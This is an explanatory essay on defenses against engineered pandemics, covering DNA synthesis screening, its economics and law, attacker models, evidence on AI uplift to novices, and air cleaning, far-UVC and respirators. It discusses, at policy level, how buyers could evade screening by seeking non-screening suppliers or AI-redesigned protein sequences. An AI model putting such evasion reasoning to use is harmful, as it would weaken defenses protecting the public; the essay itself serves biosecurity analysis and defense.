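Laboratories used to need a sample of a virus to work with its genes. Today they can look up the genetic sequence online and order matching DNA from a company that makes it chemically. Researchers use this synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and cancer treatments, but in 2002 a team also used it to make poliovirus without a natural sample. That DNA cost $300,000. It would now cost less than $1,000, according to the Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Suppliers try to keep attackers from doing the same by screening what each customer is ordering and who the customer is before they ship.

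### Checking the order and the customer

An order is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for DNA's building blocks. Screening software compares the string with a database of "sequences of concern" from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If there is a match, the supplier looks more closely at the customer's employer, past publications and any sanctions, because vaccine developers, for example, have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses. If the supplier still sees no good reason for the order, it can turn the order down and report it.

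The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and its research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where defenders might intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen uses synthetic DNA, and screeners can infer something about a buyer's purpose from the sequence, which they can't do from an order for pipettes. Screening is still an incomplete control because researchers can also modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a report in *China Science Daily*.

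Suppliers have little selfish reason to screen, because the benefit goes to everyone who avoids a pandemic, while the supplier pays for the staff and loses impatient customers. In Varian's terms, each supplier has a small v and a c above zero. Competitors that skip the checks can offer lower prices and faster delivery, which *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) calls a collective action problem. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of leading companies, has nevertheless screened voluntarily for more than a decade. Screening seems uncommon outside such groups. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, though some of the others may screen without advertising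 it.

A buyer refused by one supplier can try another. Suppliers that do screen have drawn up their own lists of dangerous sequences, so one may accept an order that another would reject, as *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns. Screening therefore looks like a weakest-link defense.

### Does one careless supplier undo the rest?

The Institute for Progress thinks the weakest-link view is wrong here, because a buyer may not know which supplier is careless. It compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars did.

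The analogy is weaker than it looks because a professional thief steals many cars, so the risk accumulates. If each car has a 2 per cent chance of carrying a transmitter, a thief who steals 50 has a 64 per cent chance of taking at least one of those, but someone who needs a single delivery of DNA would face the 2 per cent risk only once. Screening therefore needs far higher coverage than LoJack did, and the Institute's target is more than 80 per cent of suppliers by 2030.

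A simple calculation shows what such a target could achieve. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen and d the chance that a screen catches a dangerous order. A buyer who picks suppliers at random then meets a refusal with probability q = c × d. After each refusal, let r be the chance that the supplier's report leads police to the buyer in time. Otherwise the buyer tries again. The chance S that the buyer eventually gets the DNA satisfies

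S = (1 − q) + q(1 − r)S

because the order either goes through at once or fails and leaves the buyer free to start over. Solving for S gives

S = (1 − q) / (1 − q(1 − r))

If screens catch nine dangerous orders in ten, the results are:

| Suppliers that screen | Buyer succeeds if police never act on reports | Buyer succeeds if half of reports stop the buyer | Buyer succeeds if every report stops the buyer |
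|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 100 per cent | 90 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 100 per cent | 71 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 100 per cent | 44 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 18 per cent | 10 per cent |

If suppliers refuse orders and nobody follows up, a patient buyer eventually succeeds. Reporting makes partial coverage worthwhile, even against members of the apocalyptic residual who do not mind being caught after an attack, because an arrest beforehand still stops them. The Institute's more detailed model, which also includes deterrence, gives similar results. Raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent achieves almost nothing, but the benefits rise quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60 per cent.

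All the figures below 100 per cent assume that the buyer is guessing which suppliers do not screen. Once buyers can find out, they go straight to one of those suppliers, and screening becomes a weakest-link problem again. The Institute therefore opposes publishing lists of suppliers that screen. The United States is about to publish one. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that federal health officials will keep a public list of approved suppliers, because researchers need to know where they may buy. A supplier missing from the list might still screen, but the list would narrow an attacker's search.

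The 44 per cent in the table is also a very high leak rate compared with the 1 in 1,000 required earlier for even ten million potential attackers. Screening at that level would be nearly useless against hundreds of competent attempts a year, but it would delay a catastrophe if attempts were rare. If one group every ten years got far enough to order the DNA, and would always succeed without screening, a 44 per cent success rate would lengthen the average wait for a catastrophe from 10 years to about 23. The Institute makes this limited case for screening, as a way to delay attackers while others develop and distribute vaccines and protective equipment.

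### Fewer suppliers and locked machines

Bostrom proposed a more drastic arrangement, in which governments would have a small number of closely monitored providers offer DNA synthesis as a service instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. Having fewer suppliers makes a weakest-link problem much easier to solve. If each of 200 suppliers had an independent 99 per cent chance of screening properly, the chance that all of them did would be only 13 per cent. With five suppliers, it would be 95 per cent.

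The market is already somewhat concentrated. About 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA, and about 70 per cent of them are in the United States, China and the European Union. Long, accurate DNA is difficult to make, so buyers cannot easily produce it in a home laboratory. But reducing the number of suppliers to a handful would mean closing profitable businesses, and each government would have to agree to close its own. The remaining companies would also face little competition, which could raise prices for researchers.

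Benchtop synthesizers print DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no outside supplier sees the order. Manufacturers can instead build the screening into the machine. A policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026 will require federally funded laboratories to buy only synthesizers that run only jobs that an approved screening service has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* counts this among the policy's strengths, because the previous rules covered only the sale of the machines.

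Such a lock comes close to a purely technical defense, because it works even if the owner is careless. But each manufacturer has to include it, and a determined owner may try to remove it. Gronvall also notes that the policy covers new machines but not the many already in laboratories. It encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but doesn't require it. The Institute for Progress wrote in June that no one in the world was working full-time on securing benchtop machines.

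### Test orders and redesigned proteins

Researchers have tested whether suppliers check orders and whether screening software recognizes dangerous ones. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped pieces of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus in a test the FBI approved in advance. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, says later tests found several American companies willing to send fragments of tightly regulated viruses to home addresses without asking questions. Staff of the Institute for Progress had a short piece of the Ebola genome delivered to their shared office, also without being asked questions.

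These tests show that suppliers fail to stop orders they should at least question. They do not show that the buyer could have made a virus, because a fragment is harmless by itself and turning fragments into a working pathogen takes skill and equipment. They also do not measure how many real attackers place such orders. If a team has told the FBI in advance, it cannot find out whether a suspicious order would have led to an investigation, which the table above suggests matters a great deal. The Institute says that experts hotly debated the method of one such study, but that several unpublished studies, done with help from industry and government, confirmed that present screening is inadequate.

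In a paper in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by researchers at Microsoft reported using AI to design tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 harmful proteins and testing whether four screening tools would recognize the DNA for making them. Some of the tools missed many of the altered versions. The team told the tools' developers about the problem privately before publishing. After repairs, the tools caught on average about 97 per cent of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

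The experiment took place entirely on computers. Nobody made the proteins, so how many would have been harmful is unknown. Protein toxins also do not spread from person to person as viruses do. The 97 per cent is an average over designs from the AI tools of the time, and newer tools could produce designs that the repaired software misses. Still, the result is an encouraging sign that defenders can respond quickly once they know of a weakness. A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), found that two of four recently repaired tools could reliably recognize pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and that upgrades improved the other two.

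Clever evasion is also a less urgent problem than the many suppliers that do not screen at all, since an attacker can order from them without using AI to get past the software. If only half of suppliers screen and every report stops the buyer, raising the share of dangerous orders that screens catch from 90 to 97 per cent cuts the buyer's chance of success from 55 to about 52 per cent. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from half to 80 per cent, with the software still catching 90 per cent of dangerous orders, cuts it from 55 to 28 per cent.

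### Making it cheap to take part

Several groups have tried to answer suppliers' strongest objection to screening. SecureDNA, based in Switzerland, offers a free service that checks orders in encrypted form. The supplier's computer encrypts the sequence before sending it, and SecureDNA compares it with a list of hazards encrypted the same way. This protects the designs of companies with valuable research and hides the list, which attackers could use as a guide.

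The Common Mechanism, another free tool, instead lets anyone inspect its workings. Its developers wanted a broadly acceptable baseline that suppliers in any country could use. Shared standards and test sets would also let outsiders compare tools, so that a supplier could not satisfy a screening rule with a tool that catches little.

The Institute for Progress argues that checking the sequence is now so cheap that no supplier can credibly claim to be unable to afford it. Checking the customer costs more because employees have to look up each person's background. The Institute cites a study in which AI assistance cut this remaining part of c about twelvefold, from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer, and was at least as accurate as human reviewers.

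Google DeepMind is also working on a hidden watermark for proteins that its AI designs. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept that leaves the protein's function intact. A supplier could use the watermark to identify where a design came from. But an attacker could choose a design tool that doesn't add one, so this defense would again depend on nearly every developer taking part.

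Cheap tools make it easier for suppliers to agree to screen orders, but screening still costs them a little and brings them no private benefit. Many of the suppliers that do screen have therefore asked governments to require it of everyone. In June 2026, American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). According to the letter, records would let investigators trace a threat that had slipped past the initial check (GEN, *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*), and knowing this would deter some people.

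### The law in late 2026

American policy began with voluntary measures. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government issued guidance in 2010 as a "best practice" (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). A 2024 framework tied screening to federal research money, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the replacement arrived 15 months late.

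The November 2026 policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more using a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

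NTI welcomes these penalties but notes that they affect only people who want federal money. Private laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from any supplier. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A future president could also rewrite the policy, and NIST may not get the funding its work depends on. Two bills in Congress could extend the requirement to private sales. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* reports that California is considering its own law, and warns that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules.

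A Council of the EU document describes member states' screening rules as divergent or absent. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed the European Biotech Act, a regulation that would control listed sequences and equipment. The EESC (2026), an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, wants the regulation to also require a license to receive dangerous sequences, similar to the controls on chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers did not debate the regulation until June 2026, when they also agreed a position on a companion law about genetically modified microbes.

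The United Kingdom published voluntary guidance in 2024 and has since named mandatory screening a priority. The Institute for Progress cites an analysis that found each £1 spent on a British mandate would bring £3.50 in benefits from pandemic prevention. China has more suppliers than any other country. Its 2021 Biosecurity Law regulates biotechnology in general terms but does not explicitly require screening of DNA orders, though the Institute says leading Chinese companies have taken significant voluntary steps.

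| | Share of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA | Binding | Voluntary or pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 33 per cent | No specific screening mandate | Leading companies screen |
| United States | 25 per cent | Rules for federally funded buyers, in full force from October 2027 | Screening for private buyers; bills in Congress |
| European Union | 11 per cent | No EU-wide mandate | Proposed regulation |
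| United Kingdom | Not listed separately | No mandate | Guidance; mandate a stated priority |

If the United States, China and the European Union all required screening and enforced it perfectly, they would cover about 70 per cent of suppliers, short of the Institute's 80 per cent target. Voluntary screening elsewhere might make up the difference. Today no large market legally requires its suppliers to screen every customer. Both percentages are shares of companies, and an attacker needs only one company that does not screen, however small its sales.

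### Strong attackers and weak ones

Screening makes most sense if the likely attacker is a person or small group that has to buy DNA from someone else. A government with a secret weapons program can make its own. *Who should we fear more* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) examines which kind of attacker is more likely to cause a biological disaster. Its model treats an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. In the model, a few actors have great power, defined as a combination of resources and intent, and a very large number have little.

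Suppose, using invented numbers, that one expert team has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step in the chain, and each of a million amateurs has a 10 per cent chance. If an attack takes ten steps, the team has a 35 per cent chance of success (0.9¹⁰). Each amateur's chance is 0.1¹⁰, so the chance that even one of the million succeeds is only about 1 in 10,000. If an attack takes three steps, the team's chance rises to 73 per cent, but about a thousand amateurs succeed. At least one amateur is more likely to succeed than the team only if the attack takes six steps or fewer.

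Sandberg and Nelson similarly conclude that a powerful actor is the more likely culprit when causing harm requires many steps, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, the danger shifts toward weak actors. This complicates the account of Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which the danger comes from the sheer number of people. At present, governments and well-equipped laboratories may be a greater concern than lone amateurs, and DNA screening does little about governments. But a technology that removed several steps at once could quickly make amateurs the greater concern, and screening is one of the few measures that adds a step back.

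The model's accuracy depends on its assumptions about power and steps, which nobody can measure well. The steps are also not independent, since someone who can complete the hardest one can probably complete the rest.

### Does AI help beginners?

AI could help attackers even if the number of steps stayed the same. If it doubled each amateur's chance of completing each step from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance of completing all ten would rise about a thousandfold. In the example above, the odds that at least one of a million amateurs succeeds would go from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10. Screening that stopped just over half of buyers would lower those odds only to about 1 in 20.

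The evidence on how much AI helps is mixed. On a 2025 test of practical virology knowledge, OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialties. People without training can therefore now get advice that used to require an expert, but the test did not measure whether they can carry it out.

In a trial that the research group Active Site published in early 2026, 153 people with little laboratory experience had several weeks to attempt a set of harmless tasks, some using AI models and others only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

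This is good evidence that AI in mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit, and the example above shows that moderate benefits at each step can multiply into a large one. AI models have also improved greatly since then. The Institute for Progress expects that AI will soon let many more people do sophisticated laboratory work, and the trial gives little reason to doubt this.

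### Writing the tool and getting others to use it

One small organization could write screening software good enough for the whole world and give it away without anyone else's permission. This solved the best-shot part of the problem. But SecureDNA and the developers of the Common Mechanism cannot make a supplier install their tools or make the police follow up on a report.

A large buyer has more influence over suppliers. The Institute for Progress spoke with a German supplier that started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) suggest in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American market-access rules could spread screening to other countries in this way, without a treaty. Few governments have a research budget big enough to do the same. The method uses money and law to get a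 technical tool adopted, and it works on suppliers that want American grant recipients as customers. A company that sells only to private buyers in a country with no screening law can ignore both the free software and the American list, and only its own government can compel it to screen.

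## Clean air and protective equipment against engineered pandemics

DNA screening fails if one supplier sells to the wrong buyer. Clean air and protective equipment aim to block infection, so they can work even if nobody has found the attacker. An air filter traps particles whatever virus they carry, and a good respirator works as well against an unknown pathogen as a familiar one. This makes physical protection the strongest candidate so far for a purely technical defense against a pandemic. People still have to wear respirators or install air filters, though, and the number of people who must act differs greatly between the two.

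### Delay, detect, defend

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of SecureDNA, has proposed a program in which physical protection is the last of three steps. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he estimated that about 30,000 people had the training to assemble a virus from published instructions. They did not yet know of a virus likely to start a new pandemic, but he feared that well-meaning researchers would identify one.

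"Delay" means keeping that knowledge and the necessary DNA from attackers for as long as possible, through screening, liability insurance and a treaty against the most dangerous experiments. "Detect" means sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater at airports and looking for any sequence that becomes exponentially more common, including ones nobody has seen before. Esvelt estimated that doing this at all 328 American ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year. "Defend" means physically preventing infection.

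Esvelt did not want to rely on vaccines, because they take too long to reach people. Governments hope to have a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus. But the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus had infected a quarter of the US population within 100 days of being sequenced in November 2021. An attacker could also choose a pathogen that existing vaccines and drugs do not stop.

*The Four Pillars* similarly argues for general defenses because a creative attacker has too many options for defenders to prepare for each one. It recommends protective equipment, physical barriers and sterilization in buildings, early detection, and medical remedies developed after an attack begins. AI could increase the number of capable attackers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after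 testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Clean air protects even people who have never heard of the outbreak, whereas respirators help only if people know they are in danger and put them on. This difference matters most when a pathogen spreads undetected.

### Filters and ultraviolet lamps

An infected person breathes out tiny droplets that can float in a closed room for a long time. Engineers use air changes per hour to measure how quickly a room gets rid of them. Reed (2010), in *The History of Ultraviolet Germicidal Irradiation for Air Disinfection*, explains that one air change in a perfectly mixed room removes only about 63 per cent of airborne microbes, because the incoming fresh air mixes with the old air. A device that kills or traps the same share of microbes provides one "equivalent" air change.

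As long as an infected person stays in the room, the amount of virus in the air settles at a level inversely proportional to the number of air changes. If a room already has a air changes per hour and a device adds b more, the amount of virus falls by the share

b / (a + b)

In a room with two air changes per hour, adding eight more removes 80 per cent of the airborne virus. Removing 90 per cent requires adding 18, so each further percentage point requires more added ventilation than the last.

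The simplest method is filtration, in which a fan pushes air through a dense mat of fibers that catches the droplets. Airliners do this very well, with more than 20 air changes per hour, but Esvelt notes that bringing ordinary buildings up to that level is expensive and often noisy.

Conventional germicidal lamps emit ultraviolet light at 254 nanometers, which damages microbes' DNA so that they cannot reproduce. Because this light also burns skin and eyes, installers aim it across the room above people's heads and rely on air currents or a slow fan to carry microbes up into it. In a 1975 experiment that Reed describes, one 17-watt lamp added the equivalent of ten air changes per hour to a room of about 200 square feet. By the formula above, that would remove 83 per cent of the virus from a room that already had two air changes per hour. The method works less well in very humid air, and low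 ceilings leave little space for it.

Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, is short-wavelength ultraviolet, usually 222 nanometers. Proteins absorb it so strongly that it hardly gets through the dead outer layer of the skin or the film of tears over the eye. Lamps can therefore shine on the whole room while people are in it and clean the air between people who are talking.

### How much far-UVC is safe?

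Esvelt cites encouraging but limited evidence that far-UVC is safe. Hairless mice prone to skin cancer showed no effects after 66 weeks of exposure, and a very high dose gave human skin only a slight bronze tint. *Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months* describes the evidence on skin as fairly robust within current limits but says there is much less on eyes. *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies* (2023), a scientific review, calls for long-term trials at high doses.

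The lamps also produce ozone, which reacts with other chemicals in indoor air and can form harmful particles. According to slides published by the US Food and Drug Administration, these effects are significant only in certain rooms and only when lamps exceed current dose limits.

Dose limits affect how useful far-UVC lamps can be. According to Esvelt, an international commission on radiation safety allowed 23 millijoules per square centimeter a day, while an American body allowed 478 on the skin, about 20 times as much. Esvelt estimates that one or two millijoules per square centimeter inactivates 90 per cent of pathogens. In a recent Danish trial that followed the stricter limit, the light in common rooms averaged about 1.27 microwatts per square centimeter, which takes 13 to 26 minutes to deliver that dose. Some experiments with airborne bacteria suggest that far-UVC works much faster,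 at a rate equivalent to 35 to 184 air changes per hour.

By Esvelt's estimates, lamps within the stricter limit would clean the air of a shared room but do little to protect two people talking to each other. For that, Esvelt would want one millijoule every second, which over eight hours adds up to 60 times the American daily limit. He suggests lights that brighten only when someone speaks or coughs, but current lamps cannot switch that quickly.

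Filters and upper-room lamps avoid most of these questions. *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped?* therefore favors supporting germicidal light in general rather than a single wavelength.

### Lamps in schools and care homes

The most famous trial of ultraviolet light took place in day schools in suburban Philadelphia between 1937 and 1941. William Wells, who had shown that diseases can spread through droplets floating in the air, installed upper-room lamps in some schools and not in others. Excluding children who caught measles from siblings, 53.6 per cent of susceptible children caught the disease in the schools without lamps, compared with 13.3 per cent in the schools with them. The New Republic's *In 1941 We Thought We Could Eradicate Airborne Diseases*, a press account from the time, reports that the researchers were surprised that the lamps checked the epidemic among young children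 while it spread widely in the older classes.

Other researchers could not repeat this success, including in large rural schools in New York State and in schools in Britain. Reed attributes this to the children catching measles outside the classroom, for example on the school bus. This was unlikely in Wells's wealthy suburb.

Suppose that during an outbreak a child has a 90 per cent chance of catching measles in class and a separate 90 per cent chance of catching it on the bus. Without lamps, the chance of catching it in at least one place is 99 per cent. If lamps cut the classroom risk to 20 per cent, the overall risk falls only to 92 per cent. Researchers who counted sick children would conclude that the lamps barely worked.

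People proposed this explanation after the trials failed, so it needs support from other evidence. Reed describes two studies in which the subjects had little or no chance of infection outside the treated air. During the 1957 influenza pandemic, 18.9 per cent of patients in a hospital ward without lamps caught the virus, compared with 1.9 per cent in a ward with them. In Lima, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs for 535 days. Tuberculosis infected 34.9 per cent of the animals that breathed the air on days when the lamps were off, compared with 9.5 per cent of those that breathed it on days when the lamps were on.

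Care homes resemble the schools more than the guinea pig cages. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues divided each of four Australian homes into two zones for their study, *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*. They switched on ultraviolet devices in one zone for six weeks, then swapped the zones after a break, and repeated this seven times between 2021 and 2023. Residents had an average of 3.81 respiratory infections per zone in each period with the devices on and 4.17 with them off, a 9 per cent difference that could easily be due to chance. A later analysis of the whole trial, which the researchers had not planned in advance, found 12.2 per cent fewer infections per week with the devices on.

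The devices were in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms, but not in residents' bedrooms, and people moved freely between the zones. If the devices prevented 80 per cent of infections where they operated, a 9 per cent reduction overall would mean only about 11 per cent of infections happened there. The devices may also have been less effective, and the trial's results fit either explanation.

| Where researchers tested the lamps | Infection without lamps | Infection with lamps | Chance of infection elsewhere |
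|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia schools, measles | 53.6 per cent | 13.3 per cent | Low |
| Hospital wards, influenza | 18.9 per cent | 1.9 per cent | Low |
| Guinea pigs in Lima, tuberculosis | 34.9 per cent | 9.5 per cent | Almost none |
| Australian care homes, all respiratory infections | 4.17 per zone per period | 3.81 per zone per period | High |

The pattern fits Reed's explanation, though the studies differ in many other ways and the early ones were small.

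Far-UVC has had only a preliminary test in care homes. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) compared ten Danish homes without lamps with two that had them, one only in common rooms and the other in residents' rooms as well. After adjusting for age, they found 88 per cent fewer hospital-treated infections in the home with lamps only in common rooms, but only 31 per cent fewer in the home with more lamps. The 31 per cent difference could be due to chance.

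More lamps should not have produced a smaller benefit, so something other than the light probably explains much of the first result. The team did not assign homes at random, and the home with the large reduction also cleaned its common rooms daily, unlike most of the others. The count included urinary infections, many of which come from a person's own bacteria. At least one author is affiliated with the company that made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call for a randomized trial before anyone relies on the findings.

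*Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* describes a trial in Canadian care homes that should provide better evidence. It will count infections over three years, comparing far-UVC lamps with identical-looking ones that give off only visible light, so neither staff nor residents know which they have. But these lamps are also only in common areas, so a disappointing result could have the same two explanations as the Australian one. Facilities Dive quotes the Harvard researcher Michael Klompas as saying that air cleaning has so far shown "a limited impact on preventing infections".

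### Respirators protect the wearer

A respirator goes wherever its wearer goes, so it also works on the school bus. It seals against the face and filters each breath. *The Four Pillars* compares the main types:

| Type | Approximate reduction in what the wearer inhales | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Less than 10 times | 5 to 10 cents |
| Disposable N95 | 10 to 100 times | $0.50 to $1 |
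| Elastomeric half-mask | 100 to 1,000 times or more | $20 to $80 |
| Powered respirator | 10,000 times | $600 to $2,500 |

An elastomeric respirator is a reusable rubber-like mask with replaceable filters. *The Four Pillars* calls it the "sweet spot" between cost and protection. A powered respirator uses a battery-powered fan to blow filtered air to the wearer.

Esvelt estimates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might inhale as many as 10,000 infectious units. Based on the figures in the table, an N95 would let through at least 100 of these, an elastomeric mask 10 to 100, and a powered respirator about one. Nobody knows exactly how many units it takes to infect a person, so even the best equipment may not always prevent infection in such an extreme case. Most exposures are much smaller.

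A respirator is the closest thing in medicine to the ring dike on Brooks's island, because it protects a person who wears it properly even if nobody else wears one. It also slows the epidemic, since the wearer is then less likely to infect others. But people have to take respirators off to eat and sleep, and they often catch diseases from the people they live with.

Esvelt's first aim is to protect enough workers to keep a society running through a very lethal pandemic. He estimates that maintaining food, water, power, policing, health care and critical manufacturing would take about 10 per cent of the American population. These workers must trust their protective equipment enough to go to work, so he wants respirators that are comfortable, even stylish, and leave most of the face visible.

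The United States is not ready to protect its essential workers in a pandemic. FAS's *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* counts about 50 million of these workers and 540 million disposable N95s in the national stockpile in 2022, enough to give each worker one a day for little more than ten days. An elastomeric mask for each worker would cost $1 billion to $4 billion in total at the prices above, not counting storage and spare filters. Masks for all 340 million Americans would cost $7 billion to $27 billion, at most about a seventh of the official price of Golden Dome.

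A single government can therefore supply this defense to its own people without any other country's agreement. RAND, an American research organization, likewise concludes that single governments, and possibly philanthropists, can make useful investments against severe pandemics.

### How much indoor air has to be clean?

Air cleaning also benefits the people in the room directly, but it ends an epidemic only if enough rooms have it. Spread has to fall by more than 1 − 1/R0, the same threshold as for vaccination. Let i be the share of infection that takes place indoors and s the share that a system prevents where someone has installed it. Coverage, c, is the share of indoor infection that would otherwise take place in those rooms. Total spread falls by i × s × c, so the epidemic dies out if

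c > (1 − 1/R0) / (i × s)

Suppose that 90 per cent of infection is indoors and that air cleaning prevents 80 per cent of it where installed. These numbers are illustrative, and the right ones would vary with the disease. The required coverage is then:

| R0 | Required fall in spread | Required coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 2 | 50 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 3 | 67 per cent | 93 per cent |
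| 6 | 83 per cent | Impossible by air cleaning alone |

Even with a system in every room, spread would fall by only 72 per cent, enough to stop a disease with an R0 of up to about 3.6. If a quarter of indoor infection takes place at home, cleaning the air in every other building and vehicle would stop a disease with an R0 of 2 but not one with an R0 of 3.

Coverage that falls short of the threshold still slows the spread. With an R0 of 3 and half coverage, each case would infect 1.92 people instead of 3. Starting from one case, the tenth round of infection would reach about 680 people instead of 59,000. That would leave more time to hand out respirators and develop a vaccine. Other measures can also make up the difference. With an R0 of 6 and full coverage, each case would infect 1.68 others, so respirators and isolation would need to prevent about 40 per cent of the remaining infections.

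An attacker might choose a highly contagious pathogen. *Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks* estimates that mass deployment of ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light would cut the spread of a measles-like pathogen by 68 per cent. If R0 were 15, each case would still infect almost five people on average. By Bostrom's definition, a pathogen that ordinary air cleaning could stop would not be a black ball.

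Unlike a gap in DNA screening, one office with untreated air does not cancel the benefit of treating the others. A country that passed the threshold throughout its territory could stop imported cases from growing into an epidemic, whatever its neighbors did. But if the untreated buildings were all in one region, the disease could keep spreading there.

### Who would pay, and how long would it take?

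Building owners have some reason to pay for far-UVC fixtures even apart from bioterrorism, because common infections are expensive. Esvelt cites an estimate that they cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017, or about $2,000 per worker. He put the cost of the fixtures in 2022 at $10,000 to $20,000 a year for 100 square meters. If ten people work in that space, their infections cost about $20,000 a year. The lamps would have to prevent at least half of that loss to cover their cost, and the care-home results give no reason to expect that they would.

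Ultraviolet LEDs could be much cheaper, but Esvelt said their efficiency would have to improve at least fiftyfold before they could compete. Even then, an employer would consider only the savings to the business, not the benefit to strangers whom its workers would no longer infect.

Before owners install far-UVC widely, someone also has to prove that it is safe and effective. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit, published a roadmap for this in March 2025. The commentary *Lighting The Way* (Pandora Report, 2025) describes the roadmap as a guide for decision-makers, researchers, industry and public health officials. In *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (Works in Progress, 2025), Blueprint Biosecurity argued that no company could afford to produce the evidence that cautious health institutions expect. A company that did pay for it would also help its competitors.

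Producing the evidence is close to a best-shot problem, because one government or foundation could pay for studies that everyone could use. Yet *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* reports that the American program for medical countermeasures has spent most of its budget on drugs and vaccines, each typically developed for a single disease.

Installation of air-cleaning equipment has to begin before an attack. *Everyday Clean Air* argues that a country needs everyday use in perhaps 10 per cent of rooms, so that it already has factories, trained installers and a public that knows the products. Fewer colds and missed school days would have to justify that first 10 per cent, because the threat of a future pandemic will not justify it.

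Filters, upper-room lamps and elastomeric respirators are already on the market, so a government could begin buying them now. Far-UVC will probably take longer. The Canadian trial alone needs three years of data, and standards bodies would want safety studies before raising their exposure limits. Widespread use of far-UVC before the 2030s seems unlikely.

*The Four Pillars* observes that wealthy countries have largely stopped diseases from spreading through water, while respiratory diseases still cause pandemics. Part of the reason is that one treatment plant can clean a whole city's water, whereas cleaning the air requires the owners of millions of buildings to each act. A government could require clean air in its building codes, as it does with fire safety, but it would then rely on law and inspection to get the technology installed.

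### Mirror bacteria

Everything above assumes a pathogen that needs people to spread, but mirror bacteria might spread without them. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned about them in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in the journal *Science*. Some of these scientists had previously hoped to create mirror cells. Nobody can do so yet, and the group thought it would take at least a decade.

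The group feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognize mirror bacteria, and that the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack them. The bacteria could then persist outdoors and infect many species. The scientists acknowledged that much of this was uncertain, but they recommended that nobody build mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt. They saw no need to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

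Researchers and officials discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror life, but its recommendations are not binding.

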